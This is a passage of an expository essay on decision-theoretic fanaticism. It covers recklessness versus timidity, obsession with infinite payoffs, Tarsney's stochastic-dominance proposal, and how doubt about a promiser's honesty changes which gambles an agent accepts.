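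Beckstead and Thomas therefore look for other objections. Lin lost $50 over her St Petersburg tickets because each ticket was better than every prize it could pay. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent has the same problem even if she doesn't maximize expected utility. Because she is reckless, for any payoff there is a second so large that she prefers a 1/2 chance of it to the first for sure, a third so large that she prefers a 1/4 chance of it to the second for sure, and so on. A gamble that offers all these chances is better than each of its prizes.

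For example, an agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² prefers a 1/2 chance of 8 years to one sure year, a 1/4 chance of 256 years to 8 sure years, and a 1/8 chance of 32,768 years to 256 sure years. Most people would accept that one prospect is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. But on that principle, the gamble would have to be better than itself. A reckless agent can keep the principle only if she denies an even more obvious one, that a prospect is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good whatever happens.

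Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinite payoffs. A reckless agent prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some immense but finite life to a guaranteed 100 years of life. A one-in-a-trillion chance of living forever is at least as good as the same chance of that finite life, so she prefers it to the 100 years too. The same reasoning applies to any guaranteed number of years and any chance above zero. She might reject a given finite prize because its chance is too small, but she would never reject an infinite one for that reason.

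Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 that would certainly prevent one death from malaria if she spent it on bed nets. She could instead fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may fill the universe in the distant future. There is a tiny chance that this research would allow infinitely many happy lives, but only with her money. Wilkinson concludes that funding the research is better, even if the chance is 1 in 10^100.

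An obsession with infinite payoffs can last as long as there is any doubt that they are impossible. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that an infinite payoff is impossible. They could build a magnificent finite utopia, but if they are obsessed with infinity, they will probably spend nearly everything on searching for an infinite payoff, and keep searching as they grow more certain that they won't find one.

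Today the obsession might change people's reasons more than their actions, because whatever helps civilization survive and flourish probably also gives it the best chance of finding an infinite good, if there is one. But the main reason not to smoke would then be the chance of living until somebody discovers how to live forever, and avoiding the suffering of lung cancer would be a minor one.

Giving different infinities different sizes doesn't remove the problem. Ord accepts that on many theories any chance of an infinitely valuable option beats every finite one, and he lists this among the challenges for his own theory. Large finite prizes cause much the same trouble, so he doubts that the solution, if there is one, lies in how we treat infinity.

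### Looking for a middle way

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes that an agent may choose any option that no alternative stochastically dominates. None of the devil's tickets dominates another, because each is slightly less likely than the last to give at least a year but can give more. So the woman may stop at any ticket. On its own, this rule permits far too much, since it would let an agent pass up a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives for a 51% chance of saving ten.

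The rule becomes stricter when the agent cares about the total value of the world and is unsure what that total is. Suppose an option has a 50% chance of costing one life and a chance p of saving two, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is positive if p is above 25%. For any given total, winning raises the world to it if the world would otherwise have fallen up to two lives short, and losing drops the world below it if the world would otherwise have passed it by less than one life. If the agent's uncertainty is spread widely, the world is nearly twice as likely to be in that two-life range below the total as in the one-life range above it. In Tarsney's example, the agent is 95% sure that the rest of the world's value lies within a range of 1,000 lives. The option then dominates doing nothing if p is above 25.226%, so for ordinary gambles the agent must choose almost exactly as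 an expected value maximizer would.

But the rule never requires the agent to give up a sure life for a long shot with less than about a 0.6% chance of success, even if the prize is a googolplex of lives. With the same background uncertainty, a sure extra life reduces the chance of ending up below any very bad total by about 0.6% of its original value. A gamble can't reduce that chance by a larger fraction than its own probability of success.

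But Tarsney deliberately made that range unrealistically narrow. If the agent's uncertainty is a thousand times wider, the limit falls to about six in a million. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney thinks our real uncertainty, for instance about how many planets are inhabited, is great enough to require some gambles with a chance of only one in a billion. The rule also makes a choice on Earth depend on uncertainty about remote places, which Wilkinson considers absurd. A defender of the rule has to accept that dependence, because without it the rule couldn't require even ordinary good gambles.

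Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that people who dislike recklessness should be careful about what they replace it with. Real decisions seldom involve a choice between certainty and a long shot. A voter, for example, slightly raises her candidate's chance of winning from something like 50%, rather than from zero to one in a million. To avoid recklessness in these cases too, an agent would need a rule such as "a sure extra year is worth more than any change of 1 in 1,000 in the probabilities, whatever is at stake".

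Suppose an agent with that rule is certain to live 1,001 more years, and a lottery has 1,000 equally likely numbers. Somebody offers her a trade in which she gains one year for certain but loses 1,001 years if number 1 comes up. She accepts, then accepts the same trade for number 2, number 3, and so on through number 1,000. Whichever number comes up, she has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,001, so she is now certain to live 1,000 years instead of 1,001. Each trade was an improvement by her rule, but together they left her plainly worse off.

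Bounded utility and tail discounting avoid this circle only because they are less cautious than they look. If humanity will probably survive and do very well, an agent with bounded utility may prefer a tiny reduction in extinction risk to a sure improvement in a world already near the upper bound. An agent who ignores the tails of the distribution still gives full weight to a small reduction in a sizeable risk.

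Tarsney suggests letting an agent have no preference between some options without treating them as equally good. The agent starts by preferring only what is obviously better, and each choice then commits her to a preference. She could accept 999 of the trades above, but she would have to refuse the last one, because she already prefers her original 1,001 years to the final 1,000. The devil couldn't lead her in a circle of trades either. Her rule is still technically timid, because there is some trade she doesn't regard as an improvement however many years he adds. But she isn't required to refuse that trade, which makes her timidity easier to accept.

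Uncertainty about ethics may bring recklessness back. Suppose an agent is almost sure that value has a ceiling but gives a small credence to a theory on which it has none. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if she handles this doubt with expected utility theory, and prefers one option to another whenever every theory she takes seriously ranks it as better, her utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. If one function in the sum has no limit, neither does the total, so she is reckless however little weight that function gets. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, finds the same problem in the view that we should treat moral uncertainty the way expected value theory treats factual uncertainty. The agent could avoid the problem by acting only on the theory she finds most credible, but then she would ignore all her other moral doubts.

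### An honest devil and a lying stranger

Beckstead and Thomas suggest that recklessness seems so foolish partly because people suspect a trick. In real life, somebody who offers 10^50,000 years is lying. The trilemma leaves out this suspicion because it is about how to rank prospects once their probabilities are settled, as they are in the story. A credence penalty therefore can't resolve the trilemma.

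If the devil might be lying, which trades she should make depends on the form of her doubt. Suppose she values years linearly and thinks there is a fixed chance t that he honours any of his tickets. God's ticket doesn't depend on the devil's honesty, so she makes the first trade only if t is above about 10%. After that, every ticket she holds or could get depends on the devil, so t affects both sides of each trade equally, and she makes the other 49,999 trades as if she trusted him completely.

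If her credence falls as the promise grows, she can stop him. With a linear penalty, each new ticket has ten times the years but is a tenth as credible, and the extra 0.1% risk makes it slightly worse than the last, so she keeps God's ticket. But if the devil is honest, she has turned down a 99% chance of ten billion years.

For a reckless agent, this kind of doubt is the only protection against a liar who keeps raising his promise. A ceiling on utility gives some protection even without such doubt. The agent with u = x/(x + 100) won't exchange a sure year for any promise if her credence in it is below about 1%. If her credence is higher, a liar can still take her year by promising enough. She will also refuse most of an honest devil's trades.
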